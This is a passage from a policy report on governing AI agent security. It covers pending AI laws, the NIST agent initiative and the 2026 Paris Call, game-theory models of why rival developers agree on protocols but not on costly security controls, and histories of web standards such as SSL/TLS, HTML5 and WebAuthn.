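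- California's AB 1405 proposes a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way for the public to report misconduct. It would affect agent security only indirectly, because it deals with who may audit and not with what a secure agent must do.
- Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. An auditor would examine agent security only to the extent that the developer's safety plan or the standard behind the audit covered it.

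SB 813 is the closest of these to a FINRA for AI, because a public authority could withdraw its approval from a lax certifier. A body like SAFA might have applied for approval. But the bill relied on a reward rather than a penalty, and a developer that expected to lose few lawsuits would have had little reason to seek certification. Developers could also have chosen the most lenient certifier, unless the state had policed the certifiers closely.

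NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is Washington's main effort on agents and the federal measure that deals most directly with their security, but developers can ignore whatever it produces. ExecutiveGov lists three priorities for the initiative: promoting industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and advancing research on agent security and identity. NIST runs it through CAISI, together with its own information technology laboratory and the National Science Foundation. A later law or government purchasing rule could require companies to follow the initiative's guidance.

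### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international version of the voluntary approach. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

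The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish news report, lists the ten companies that joined them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-governmental organisations also signed. Two months earlier, Cohere's chief executive had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel. He seems to have found it easier to accept common rules when governments and smaller companies were also involved.

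The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, according to BetaKit. Google is one of SAFA's three founders, and the other two signed. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but neither country was among the first signatories. Others can still sign.

The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn early of dangers, build in ways to shut their models down, and develop and follow common technical standards. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. That directory would partly meet Wang and colleagues' demand for public verification. Tests for loss of control could cover agents that break into other organisations' systems, but none of the reported commitments deals with an agent's credentials or permissions.

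Libnanews also notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks effective enforcement. A company that signed and did nothing would risk some embarrassment, but only if outsiders could tell.

### The reply to the case for law

Opponents of early legislation can point to the EU's delay and to audits in Illinois that start two years after the incidents of 2026. Agents will have changed a good deal by then. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, made this argument to NIST, warning that static or rarely updated frameworks will struggle to keep up with agents. It asked NIST to build on existing security standards instead of starting again, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

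The Coalition's members have an interest in flexible rules, but the rapid failure of defences against prompt injection supports their argument for flexibility. That argument is weaker against duties to keep logs, report break-ins or limit what an agent can access, because a legislature could impose these without knowing how next year's attacks will work.

Companies also know more about their products than officials do, which is a good reason to consult them but not to let them decide alone. Developers have chosen not to publish much of the information that officials lack, and a law could narrow this gap by requiring disclosure.

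Diverging rules are a more practical concern. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Canadian AI policy centre, describes firms that no longer know which rules to follow, whether a state's law applies to them, or whom to hire to check their compliance. It cites datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would benefit from simpler rules, but smaller companies would probably benefit more because they have fewer lawyers.

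State laws need not conflict, however. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that they can gradually "create a de facto national standard", while warning that a patchwork of regulations would slow innovation. If states copy one another's definitions and reporting forms, a developer can comply with several laws at once. A shared technical standard would also help, because several legislatures could refer to it.

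It is still unclear what a law should refer to when no adequate standard exists. OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, its Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI, has this problem. In a markup of the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there is no agreed way to evaluate even the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", the term that determines when its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability apply. CAISI would develop the missing measurements later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

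The Institute considers the main danger to be that Congress could free developers from state AI laws before the federal rules can work. Congress could override the state laws with a single sentence, while the federal tests and definitions would take years to develop.

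## Whether competitors gain more by agreeing or by holding out

People who favor law assume that rival developers won't keep a costly security norm unless somebody makes them. People who prefer an open body, developer-led norms or a self-regulator are more hopeful. Economists have studied this question in other industries, and their answer depends on the kind of rule. Rivals who need a common format usually want to agree but disagree about whose format to use. Rivals who need a common minimum level of security may each prefer to let the other pay for it. Two games with invented numbers show the difference (in economics, a game is any situation in which one party's best choice depends on what another does).

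### Two developers and two protocols

Alder and Birch are imaginary developers, each choosing a protocol to connect its agents to tools. Alder has built its products around protocol A, and Birch around protocol B. Both would gain from a common protocol because of network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. The effect is direct when agents must share a protocol to work together. It is indirect when a protocol used by many agents attracts toolmakers, whose tools then attract more agents.

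In this table, Alder's payoff comes first and Birch's second:

| | Birch uses A | Birch uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alder uses A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alder uses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose both firms use A. Birch would prefer B, but if it switched alone its payoff would fall from 1 to 0, so it stays. Agreement on B is equally stable, because Alder would lose by leaving. Neither agreement needs an enforcer. Economists call this kind of game the "battle of the sexes", and *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of how industries settle on standards, uses it.

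The hard part is reaching an agreement. If the firms choose at the same time, each unsure what the other will do, the game has another equilibrium, in which each firm chooses at random with odds that leave its rival indifferent between insisting and giving way. Let q be the probability that Birch insists on B. If Alder insists on A, it gets 3 when Birch gives way and nothing otherwise, an average of 3(1 − q). If Alder gives way and uses B, it gets 1 when Birch insists and nothing otherwise, an average of q. The two averages are equal when 3(1 − q) = q, so q = 3/4. By the same reasoning about Birch's choice, Alder insists on A with probability 3/4.

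The firms end up on the same protocol only if exactly one of them gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/8, so they fail to match more often than not. Each expects a payoff of 3/4, less than the 1 it would get by agreeing to use its rival's protocol. If they tossed a coin and both accepted the result, each would expect 2.

Firms hold out because of the gap between winning and losing. If the winner got 9 instead of 3, each firm would insist nine times out of ten and they would match only 18% of the time. Farrell and Simcoe's survey lists several sources of this gap. A firm may have many customers it would have to move to a new design, or a head start in building products for its own design. It may own patents that others would have to license. Firms also like standards that cover the parts that complement their products and leave out the parts where they have a technical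 edge.

Developers can reduce the harm of a mismatch by supporting both protocols or writing software that translates between them. Suppose this gives each firm a payoff of 1/2 when they fail to match. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 11/12, but because failure is less harmful, each insists on its own protocol with probability 5/6 and they match only 28% of the time. Translation is fairly easy for software makers, which may help explain why rival agent protocols can coexist for some time despite the duplicated work that Du and colleagues complained about.

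MCP avoided this kind of deadlock because Anthropic had already released the protocol when OpenAI chose to support it. OpenAI knew Anthropic's choice before making its own, so its position was closer to Birch's when Alder has publicly committed to A. Anthropic later narrowed the gap between winning and losing by donating MCP to the AAIF, although its employees kept the two lead maintainer posts.

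### Committees, markets and delay

A standards committee lets Alder and Birch talk before they commit. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared committees with a market in which firms act alone and hope others follow. In their model, the committee is slower but reaches agreement more often, and it outperforms the market even after allowing for the value of speed.

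Farrell and Saloner also examined a hybrid, in which firms negotiate but any of them may break off and commit to its own technology. They found that it improves on the committee alone, because a unilateral move can end a deadlock. This result is encouraging for developers who want to release a protocol before taking it to a committee. However, it concerns compatibility, where a firm left behind has a reason to follow.

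Committees are slow because a firm can gain by holding out. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Suppose Alder and Birch are equally patient, can't compromise, and lose value with every month of delay. Conceding immediately is worth 1, and in the symmetric equilibrium each firm is indifferent between that and waiting, so each firm's expected payoff is also 1. That is more than the 3/4 each would expect from choosing blindly, but because of the delay it is only half of the 2 each would expect from a coin toss.

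However, a coin toss may select the worse protocol. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; final version 2012) adds this problem to the model by assuming that each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. When both firms follow the same strategy, the better proposal wins, but finding out which one is better requires a delay.

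Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L) / L, where W is the winner's share of the value and L is the loser's. In the protocol game above, v is (3 − 1) / 1, or 2. The delay falls towards zero as v does, and the lost value compounds as v grows. A firm that would hold out until 80% of the value remained when v was 1 would, with the same proposal, hold out until only 64% remained when v was 2. Greater impatience shortens the wait but doesn't change the share of value lost, so a fast-moving industry may decide sooner without losing any less of the value.

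Some possible remedies follow from the model. A standards body can reduce v by requiring participants to license their patents cheaply, as the W3C does with its royalty-free rule. It can also let the firms argue for a while and then have a neutral participant break the deadlock, even one who can't tell which proposal is better. A government agency could break the deadlock if the firms believed its promise to choose a standard on a set date unless the industry had already agreed on one.

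The finding that better proposals win depends on the assumption that firms hold out only because their proposals are good, but a large firm may hold out because it can afford to wait longer. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms often need a standard more urgently, so delay can favour large firms' proposals. A small toolmaker that can't sell its product until the protocol is settled is in a weak position against a laboratory with billions in revenue.

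### What commercial stakes did to the IETF

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010; final version 2012) used the IETF's archives to test part of this theory. He followed 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. As the internet turned from a research network into a commercial one, the share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Simcoe estimated this share for each working group from the email addresses on its mailing list and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

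Groups with more commercial participants might have been slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but only standards receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have much less reason to fight over the other documents. If commercial participation slows standards more than it slows these documents, conflict over the endorsement is a likely cause.

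Standards took an average of 774 days, and the other documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison group. Participation rose 30 points over the period, which amounts to about eight more months per standard.

The estimate varies in size with the method, but its direction stays the same. It falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents only within the same working group, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for the possibility that contested standards were published as ordinary documents. Conflict explains only part of the slowdown. The average time for a standard grew by about 49 days a year, but the time for the other documents also grew by 31 days a year, which suggests that ordinary factors such as a heavier workload caused much of the delay.

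The effect was strongest for protocols close to the applications people use, where technology was changing fastest and companies had products to protect. Agent protocols resemble these more than they resemble the internet's stable lower layers. If the IETF's experience carries over, a committee of agent developers can expect long arguments, but the data are more than 20 years old and can't be used to estimate how many months those arguments would last.

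Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than other documents in the main estimate. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade, since they couldn't offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee. This result was weaker than the one on commercial participation, and it was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents only within the same group. It still gives some reason to doubt that banks, consumer groups or universities would bargain on equal terms with laboratories once they have a seat.

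Longer delays aren't necessarily bad for users, because some of the extra time may produce a better standard. Simcoe doesn't try to determine whether users end up worse off, and he credits the IETF with managing a difficult transition. He chose compatibility standards partly because they enforce themselves, which let him study delay without accounting for who complied afterwards. For minimum security standards, compliance is a bigger concern than delay.

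### Choosing a friendly forum

Alder and Birch may also disagree about which standards body to use. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this choice in a 2006 paper. As Farrell and Simcoe summarise it, standards bodies differ in how sympathetic they are to a technology's suppliers and how much they care about its users. A supplier picks the friendliest body whose approval users will still trust enough to adopt the technology.

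Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005) tested the model on the rules of actual standards bodies in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. They found that the relationship between a body's friendliness to users and the concessions it demands from suppliers is weaker where suppliers have only a few bodies to choose from. This fits the theory, since suppliers with fewer options are less able to shop around.

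Agent developers can take a proposal to a growing number of standards bodies. In Lerner and Tirole's model, this choice is not all bad, because the need to persuade users limits how lenient a body can be. But that limit does little to protect people who are affected by the product but don't choose it.

### A security control that neither firm adopts

Suppose Alder and Birch already share a protocol and are considering a security control, such as a limit on what an agent may do after reading a stranger's web page. Adopting the control costs a firm 5 in engineering work and lost convenience. It prevents losses of 10 from attacks on that firm's agents: 3 to the firm, 3 to its rival and 4 to outsiders. The rival is affected because hijacked agents may attack its systems, and because a bad incident puts customers off everyone's agents.

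If both competitors adopt the control, each saves 6 (3 from its own control and 3 from its rival's) and pays 5, for a net gain of 1. If only one adopts it, the adopter saves 3 and pays 5, for a net loss of 2, while its rival saves 3 and pays nothing.

| | Birch adopts | Birch does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Alder adopts | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Alder does not adopt | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If Birch adopts the control, Alder gets 1 by adopting it and 3 by not adopting it. If Birch doesn't adopt it, Alder gets −2 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. Alder is therefore better off by 2 without the control whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm adopts and both get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had adopted. Outsiders would have gained another 8, so the firms bear only 2 of the total loss of 10.

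Meetings are far less useful in this game than in the protocol game, where a firm that promised to use A would keep its promise as long as it expected the other firm to use A too. Here Alder can promise to adopt the control, believe that Birch will adopt it, and still gain 2 by breaking its promise. A standards body that only writes the rule does not remove that incentive.

A penalty above 2 for not adopting removes the incentive to hold out. With a penalty of 2.5, Alder would do better by adopting whatever Birch did. If Birch adopted, Alder would get 1 by adopting and 0.5 by not adopting. If Birch didn't adopt, Alder would get −2 by adopting and −2.5 by not adopting. The average penalty per offender must exceed 2, so if an inspector catches only one offender in four, the penalty for those caught must exceed 8. A regulator, a self-regulator with binding contracts or a company that controls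 access to customers could impose it.

### When repeated dealings are enough

Real developers interact repeatedly, which can partly replace a penalty. Suppose the firms play the security game every year, and each adopts the control as long as the other has always done so. If either stops, the other stops permanently.

The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of profit next year. A firm that keeps adopting gets 1 + d + d² and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − d). A firm that cheats gets 3 this year and 0 every year after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 1 / (1 − d) ≥ 3, which requires d to be at least 2/3.

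The value of d depends on how much a company discounts future profit and on the chance that the relationship ends. The second factor matters for agent developers because their market can change a great deal in a year. A company that discounts next year's profit by 10% has a d of about 0.91, above the threshold, if the relationship is certain to continue. If there is a 30% chance each year that a new technology or owner makes the old understanding worthless, its d falls to about 0.64, just below the threshold.

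Firms must also be able to detect cheating. If a firm can go without the control for two years before its rival notices, it gets the payoff of 3 in both years, and the required d rises from 0.67 to about 0.82. Cheating on agent security will often be slow to detect because most developers disclose little about safety. A standards body can help by defining a test that outsiders can run, or by requiring members to report incidents quickly. Either measure reduces how patient the firms need to be, even if the body fines no one.

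Repetition doesn't guarantee adoption even when d is high enough. If each firm expects the other never to adopt, neither has a reason to start. If both do adopt, each deters the other from cheating by threatening to drop its own control in response, and outsiders would bear much of the harm if it did.

### What an agreement between rivals leaves out

So far, both firms have wanted the same outcome but had no way to secure it. If the control cost 7 instead of 5, they would no longer want it. With both adopting, each would save 6 and pay 7, for a net loss of 1. Even an industry body with perfect enforcement would have no reason to require the control, because its members would do better without it, although each firm's control would still prevent losses of 10 at a cost of 7.

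With these numbers, a firm would adopt a control on its own if it cost less than 3. If it cost between 3 and 6, rivals would gain from agreeing to adopt it, provided they could enforce the agreement. If it cost between 6 and 10, the control would still be worth having, but developers would adopt it only under outside pressure. The boundaries are invented, but as long as part of the damage falls on other people, developers will reject some worthwhile controls even when they cooperate perfectly. Giving those people votes in the standards body would address this more directly than getting developers to trust one another.

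### The economics of cooperation among AI developers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied similar reasoning to AI companies in general. They argued that competition could lead companies to spend less on safety and security than they would like, because each fears losing ground to a less careful rival. They defined cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of spending on responsible development, which companies can do while competing hard on everything else.

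Their model has a simple test. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and d when neither cooperates (here d is a payoff, not the discount factor). Cooperation becomes more attractive as p, a and b rise and as c and d fall. Askell and colleagues call these five factors high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

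In the security game, a is 1, b is −2, c is 3 and d is 0. The test becomes 3p − 2 > 3p, which is false for every value of p. Even a firm certain that its rival will adopt the norm does better by holding out, which yields 3, than by adopting, which yields 1. Trust matters only if something else changes the payoffs or the firms expect to meet again. This is a problem for norms that rely mainly on goodwill between laboratories.

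Askell and colleagues point out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but don't keep cutting safety to beat each other there. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. In 2019 they expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, regulators lack expertise, and much of the harm falls on third parties. That description still fits agents fairly well.

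Askell and colleagues take their evidence on self-regulation from older industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspector of American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They suggest the institute may do better because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. Two cases can't establish a rule, and nuclear operators have an unusually strong reason to fear each other's accidents. Still, the comparison is some evidence against relying on a self-regulator with no public authority behind it.

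Askell and colleagues deliberately examined pessimistic cases. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged research suggesting that later entrants to a market often do better. If customers will wait a few months for a safer agent, a company loses less by being careful than the model implies. But the danger grows when the leading companies are close together, because a small delay can then lose a company its place. Very rapid progress would also make the competition more like a game played once, with less time for retaliation to discourage cheating.

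### Making security worth agreeing on

Liability would change the security game most directly. If each firm had to compensate outsiders for the damage done through its agents, the control would save it 7 instead of 3, at a cost of 5. The firm would then adopt the control regardless of what its rival did. With these numbers, it only needs to expect to pay for more than half of outsiders' losses. That may be hard to arrange for agents, because attackers often use valid credentials and leave many people with losses too small to justify a lawsuit. A very large incident could also cause more damage than a firm could pay for.

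The security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore have long argued that many security failures happen because the wrong party bears the losses. Bucknall and colleagues quote their view that "incentives are becoming as important as technical design in achieving dependability". In one of their examples, cash machine fraud, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could often leave the customer with the loss. Anderson and Moore report that the British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which they attribute to carelessness among banks that were not held responsible when customers complained. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that spending more on security doesn't make up for banks not being responsible for the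 losses.

Customer demand works in the same direction. A developer will adopt the control without any agreement if doing so brings in extra business worth more than 2. But buyers must be able to recognise the safer product, and they will pay mainly to protect their own data.

A scandal that hurts both firms can make each willing to adopt the control if it expects the other to. Suppose that after a serious incident, customers desert both firms unless both adopt. Joint adoption is then worth 3 more to each firm, for a total of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. Alder now prefers to adopt if Birch does, because 4 is better than the 3 it would get by holding out. It still prefers to hold out if Birch does, because a lone adopter loses 2 and can't win the customers back. By Askell and colleagues' test, Alder should adopt if it thinks the probability that Birch will adopt is above 2/3.

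Trust now matters a great deal, and so do meetings, public pledges and audits that raise each firm's confidence in the other. The break-ins of summer 2026 may have had some of this effect on the laboratories that called for common rules in September. But as public anger fades, the extra 3 may disappear. Rivals who want to use a scandal to settle a norm have to move quickly and set up an arrangement that will last after customers stop paying attention.

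None of these changes settles which version of the control the firms should adopt. Suppose large customers will buy only from developers who pass the same security test, so that they can compare products. Alder and Birch have each designed a test that suits their own agents. If they agree on Alder's test, Alder's payoff is 3 and Birch's is 1. If they agree on Birch's test, the payoffs are reversed, and if each insists on its own, customers buy from neither. The security game has become the protocol game, in which both firms want a deal and a standards body can help them reach one. They may still argue for months over whose test to use. The customers could shorten the argument by announcing which test they will accept if the developers haven't chosen by a certain date.

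## Web standards on which rivals agreed

Browser makers have faced something like Alder and Birch's protocol game since 1994, because they compete for the same users but need the same web pages to work. They have still agreed on page formats, encryption and passwordless login, and people who want a W3C for agents usually cite these agreements. In each case, companies had working software before a standards body finished its text, so it matters who built what first and what each rival gave up for a common standard.

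### The founding of the W3C and the browser war

Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In April 1993, CERN decided to let anyone use the web's protocol and code without royalties, according to a W3C timeline (2005). Berners-Lee had been trying since March 1992 to get the IETF to take charge of web standards, and it took him until nearly the end of 1993 to get three working groups set up, according to CSS-Tricks, a web design site. Meanwhile, new browsers were coming out every few months.

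Berners-Lee wanted his own standards body and, according to Living Internet's *World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)*, modelled it on the X Consortium, which managed a graphics standard for Unix computers. The W3C opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 1 October 1994, with support from the US defence research agency DARPA and the European Commission. W3C's *History* attributes the decision to form it to "the urging of many companies" that were investing in the web. About two dozen people attended a members' meeting that December, including representatives of browser makers and large technology companies. The website The History of the Web sums up the bargain as agreeing on the technical infrastructure and competing on the user's experience.

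The first membership terms, in W3C's *Description of the MIT W3 Consortium*, gave members less power than they have today. A full member paid $150,000 for three years and a smaller organisation could pay $15,000. Every proposal needed a member to sponsor it and supply a complete draft, which then went through at least seven months of reviews. During the last three months, someone was supposed to build a working version. Members voted after each stage, but only to advise the Director, Berners-Lee, who had "final authority on all decisions". The W3C therefore began with a neutral person who could break deadlocks, one of the remedies economists recommend for slow committees. But nothing in the terms stopped members from releasing features they had never proposed to the W3C.

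Netscape hired several programmers from Mosaic, the leading browser at the time, and released a test version of its own browser in the month the W3C opened. The browser became popular enough for Netscape to add whatever it wanted, including cookies, JavaScript and an encryption protocol (Nominet, 2025). Netscape also joined the W3C as a full member, "on principle" according to Stewart, although it qualified for the lower fee.

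Microsoft released Internet Explorer in 1995 and added its own features. By 1996, there were competing Netscape and Internet Explorer versions of HTML, the language of web pages, according to a university tutorial, *Different versions of HTML*. Microsoft also extended what scripts could do on a page. *The browser wars*, a post on the developer blog Go Make Things, gives this as the reason so many companies built internal systems for Internet Explorer.

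The W3C's own plans had less effect. A chronology by W3C (1999) lists a "failure to make progress" on the ambitious HTML 3.0 draft. In autumn 1995 the W3C brought the browser makers together, and in January 1997 it published HTML 3.2, which the tutorial describes as a standard based on current practice. HTML 4.0 followed in December. Berners-Lee said in the W3C's press release that any serious web application "should be HTML 4.0 compliant from now on", but he had no way to force browser makers to comply.

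Once both companies were willing to support a tag, the consortium could settle what it meant, which gave site owners a common core of tags. The companies gave up little, since each could keep its extra features. The browser war ended largely because Microsoft won it, with Internet Explorer holding over 90% of the market by 2002. A site that worked in Internet Explorer then worked for nearly everyone.

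### SSL, PCT and TLS

Encryption is a better precedent because each rival had its own protocol and one of them had to give way. Netscape designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) so that customers could send card numbers to online shops safely. On 23 November 1994, its co-founder Marc Andreessen (1994) announced in *info on proposed SSL protocol and Netscape implementation* that the company was proposing SSL to the W3C and publishing it in the IETF's document series. Netscape began selling SSL products in December without waiting for a reply from either body. By February 1995, Andreessen was claiming that Netscape's browser had over two million active users, in a message that cwilson (1995) quoted on a web security mailing list.

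Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, told the IETF's leaders that Netscape wanted to offer SSL as input to their security work. Taher Elgamal of Netscape then began writing a charter for an IETF working group. Minutes from July 1995 (IETF, 1995) contain a plan to have the text ready for the IETF's leadership that December, but the standard came out three years after that.

Part of the reason was Microsoft, which published its own internet security specifications in September 1995. Its press release, which Hawk (1995) forwarded to a mailing list, encouraged other developers to follow them. Microsoft's rival to SSL, Private Communication Technology (PCT), extended the second version of SSL, and only Microsoft's browser and server software supported PCT. A comparison posted by Hettinga (1995) gives two possible explanations: Microsoft might have found major flaws in SSL, or it might want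 to "own" the market for internet security software. Its writer favoured the second, but he was guessing at Microsoft's motives, and he had already built SSL into a browser, so a second protocol meant more work for him. SSL did have flaws that needed fixing, so both explanations may be partly true.

Netscape responded with a more thorough redesign, which *SSL 3.0* (Freier, Karlton and Kocher, 1995) set out in December. The competition probably improved the protocol, but it also threatened to split the market. An online shop would have had to support both protocols or lose customers who used the other browser.

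Others in the industry arranged a meeting between Netscape and Microsoft. The firm that hosted it employed the standard's future editor, who had written the reference implementation of SSL 3.0 under contract to Netscape. He later recalled that both companies agreed to support the IETF in taking over the protocol. As part of the bargain, the IETF had to make some changes to SSL 3.0 and rename it, so that it wouldn't appear to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work. The result was Transport Layer Security (TLS), whose first version was in effect SSL 3.1. In retrospect, the editor found the whole exercise silly.

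This account is one man's memory of events many years earlier, but documents from the time are consistent with much of it. The name was under discussion in May 1996, when Elgamal (1996) objected to calling the protocol STLP because an "intermediate proposal" already had that name. The editor, Tim Dierks, proposed nine technical changes that he hoped would be "non-controversial", mostly to streamline the protocol. He left out what he called "mine fields", such as password authentication. The first draft, *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Freier, Karlton and colleagues, 1996), came out on 26 November, eight days after the final version of SSL 3.0. Two of its four authors worked for Netscape and none for Microsoft. The IETF issued the finished standard, RFC 2246, in January 1999 (Dierks and Allen, 1999).

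Microsoft gave up PCT, and Netscape gave up the SSL name and the right to change the protocol by itself. Netscape's design became the standard with modest changes. The IETF contributed mainly by taking ownership of the protocol, which let Microsoft adopt a rival's design without leaving the rival in charge of it. That was valuable even though the IETF invented little of the protocol and finished its version more than four years after Netscape's first sales.

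TLS only specified how a browser and a website should encrypt their traffic, and site owners could ignore it, as many did for years.

### HTML5 and the limits of a vote

The dispute over HTML tested what a standards body can do when its members outvote the companies that have to implement the standard. After HTML 4, the W3C turned to XHTML, a stricter language it hoped would replace HTML. The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide* explains that a single syntax error could stop an XHTML page from loading properly. Browser makers knew that existing web pages were full of errors, and their users expected to see those pages anyway.

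At a W3C workshop on the future of web applications, held in San Jose in June 2004, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending ordinary HTML. Their first principle, quoted in a history of HTML5 published by O'Reilly, was backward compatibility. In their paper, as quoted in InternetNews' *Mozilla, Opera Join Forces For New W3C Proposal*, they warned of a "rising threat of single-vendor solutions" and called for browsers to ship the first versions before the end of the year.

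About 60 people attended. According to W3C (2004), the straw polls went as follows:

| Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Combine existing W3C formats, mainly for mobile devices | 19 | 0 |
| Set up a group to study web applications and plan further work | 23 | 2 |
| Extend HTML, its styling language and its scripting interface | 8 | 11 |
| Extend only HTML and its styling language | 8 | 14 |

The polls were not binding, but the W3C decided not to put resources into the browser makers' proposal. Ian Hickson of Opera, who had presented it, wrote that every browser vendor in the room favoured some version of it and that the other members "easily out-numbered" them. W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* collects his comments with those of two equally frustrated Mozilla developers. In *The non-world non-wide non-web*, one of the two, Brendan Eich, argued that people who make websites care about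 browsers' market share. All three were on the losing side, but later events proved them largely right.

Eich (2013) recalls in *Why Mozilla Matters* that he sat in a pub that evening with developers from Opera, Apple and Mozilla and suggested that they do the work themselves. Two days after the workshop, the group launched the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). It had a public mailing list, but employees of Opera and Mozilla made up more than half of its members, and Hickson (2004) told a critic that the charter was "not up for discussion".

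The founders still thought they would need the W3C. Håkon Lie of Opera pointed out that it was the only likely way to get patent holders to promise not to charge royalties. He also predicted that Microsoft would not join a group that did not legally exist. Microsoft did stay out, citing the lack of a patent policy.

By October 2006 no major browser had implemented the latest version of XHTML, according to O'Reilly's history. Berners-Lee conceded that it was "necessary to evolve HTML incrementally", and W3C's *Reinventing HTML* (2006) describes his plan for a completely new HTML group. The W3C let the group working on the new XHTML expire in 2009. For the next decade the W3C and the WHATWG each published a version of HTML, and the two versions sometimes differed.

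In 2017, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which made the four main browser engines (the software that displays pages), removed the patent obstacle by giving the WHATWG a royalty-free patent policy. They also formed its Steering Group. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* explains that anyone may contribute without a fee and that an editor judges whether a proposed feature has support from more than one browser maker. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to the Steering Group. A fifth company can be invited to join the group only if its engine gains a significant share of the market.

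In April 2018 all four browser vendors opposed the W3C's plan to approve its own new version of the DOM, the interface through which scripts change a page. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but the plan went no further, according to the news report *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*.

The two bodies settled their dispute on 28 May 2019. In the agreement published by W3C (2019), the W3C dropped its next versions of HTML and the DOM and accepted that both would be developed mainly at the WHATWG. The W3C may comment on the drafts and endorse snapshots of them as W3C standards. If it objects to a draft and several rounds of talks fail, it can withhold its endorsement or publish a different version, but publishing a different version would allow the WHATWG to end the agreement. Most of the terms are not legally binding. An update published by W3C (2021) extended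 the arrangement to more specifications.

One reader commented under W3C's announcement that the consortium had "kowtowed". W3C replied that it would keep a central role and would not endorse a text its community rejected. W3C still has some influence, especially on accessibility and privacy, where its groups review the drafts. But browser makers can ship a feature without W3C's endorsement, and W3C itself now lists the WHATWG's text as the current HTML standard.

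This history weakens the case for making agent standards fairer by giving votes to banks, websites and consumer groups. These groups could vote to stop a standards body from approving a text, but they couldn't make developers build what the majority wants, and developers who lose a vote can set up their own body. Outsiders may have more leverage over agent developers than they had over browser developers. A website that turned away a popular browser lost visitors, but a bank can refuse an agent's orders and still serve the customer through its own app.

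The browser makers' victory was probably good for users, who got better web applications without waiting for the whole web to be rewritten. The browser makers' interests on that question were close to the public's.

### WebAuthn and passwordless login

The FIDO Alliance and the W3C produced Web Authentication (WebAuthn), the browser standard behind passkeys. It is the most recent of the four precedents and the closest to the identity standards that agents need.

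When someone registers with a website, her phone, computer or security key creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the device or her passkey manager keeps the private key. When she logs in, the website sends a random challenge, which her device signs with the private key after she approves, for example with a fingerprint. The credential is tied to the site's real address, so a fake banking site can't collect a signature and use it at the real bank. According to a W3C summary (2019), the browser also controls access to the credentials to protect privacy, and the device must never act without the user's consent.

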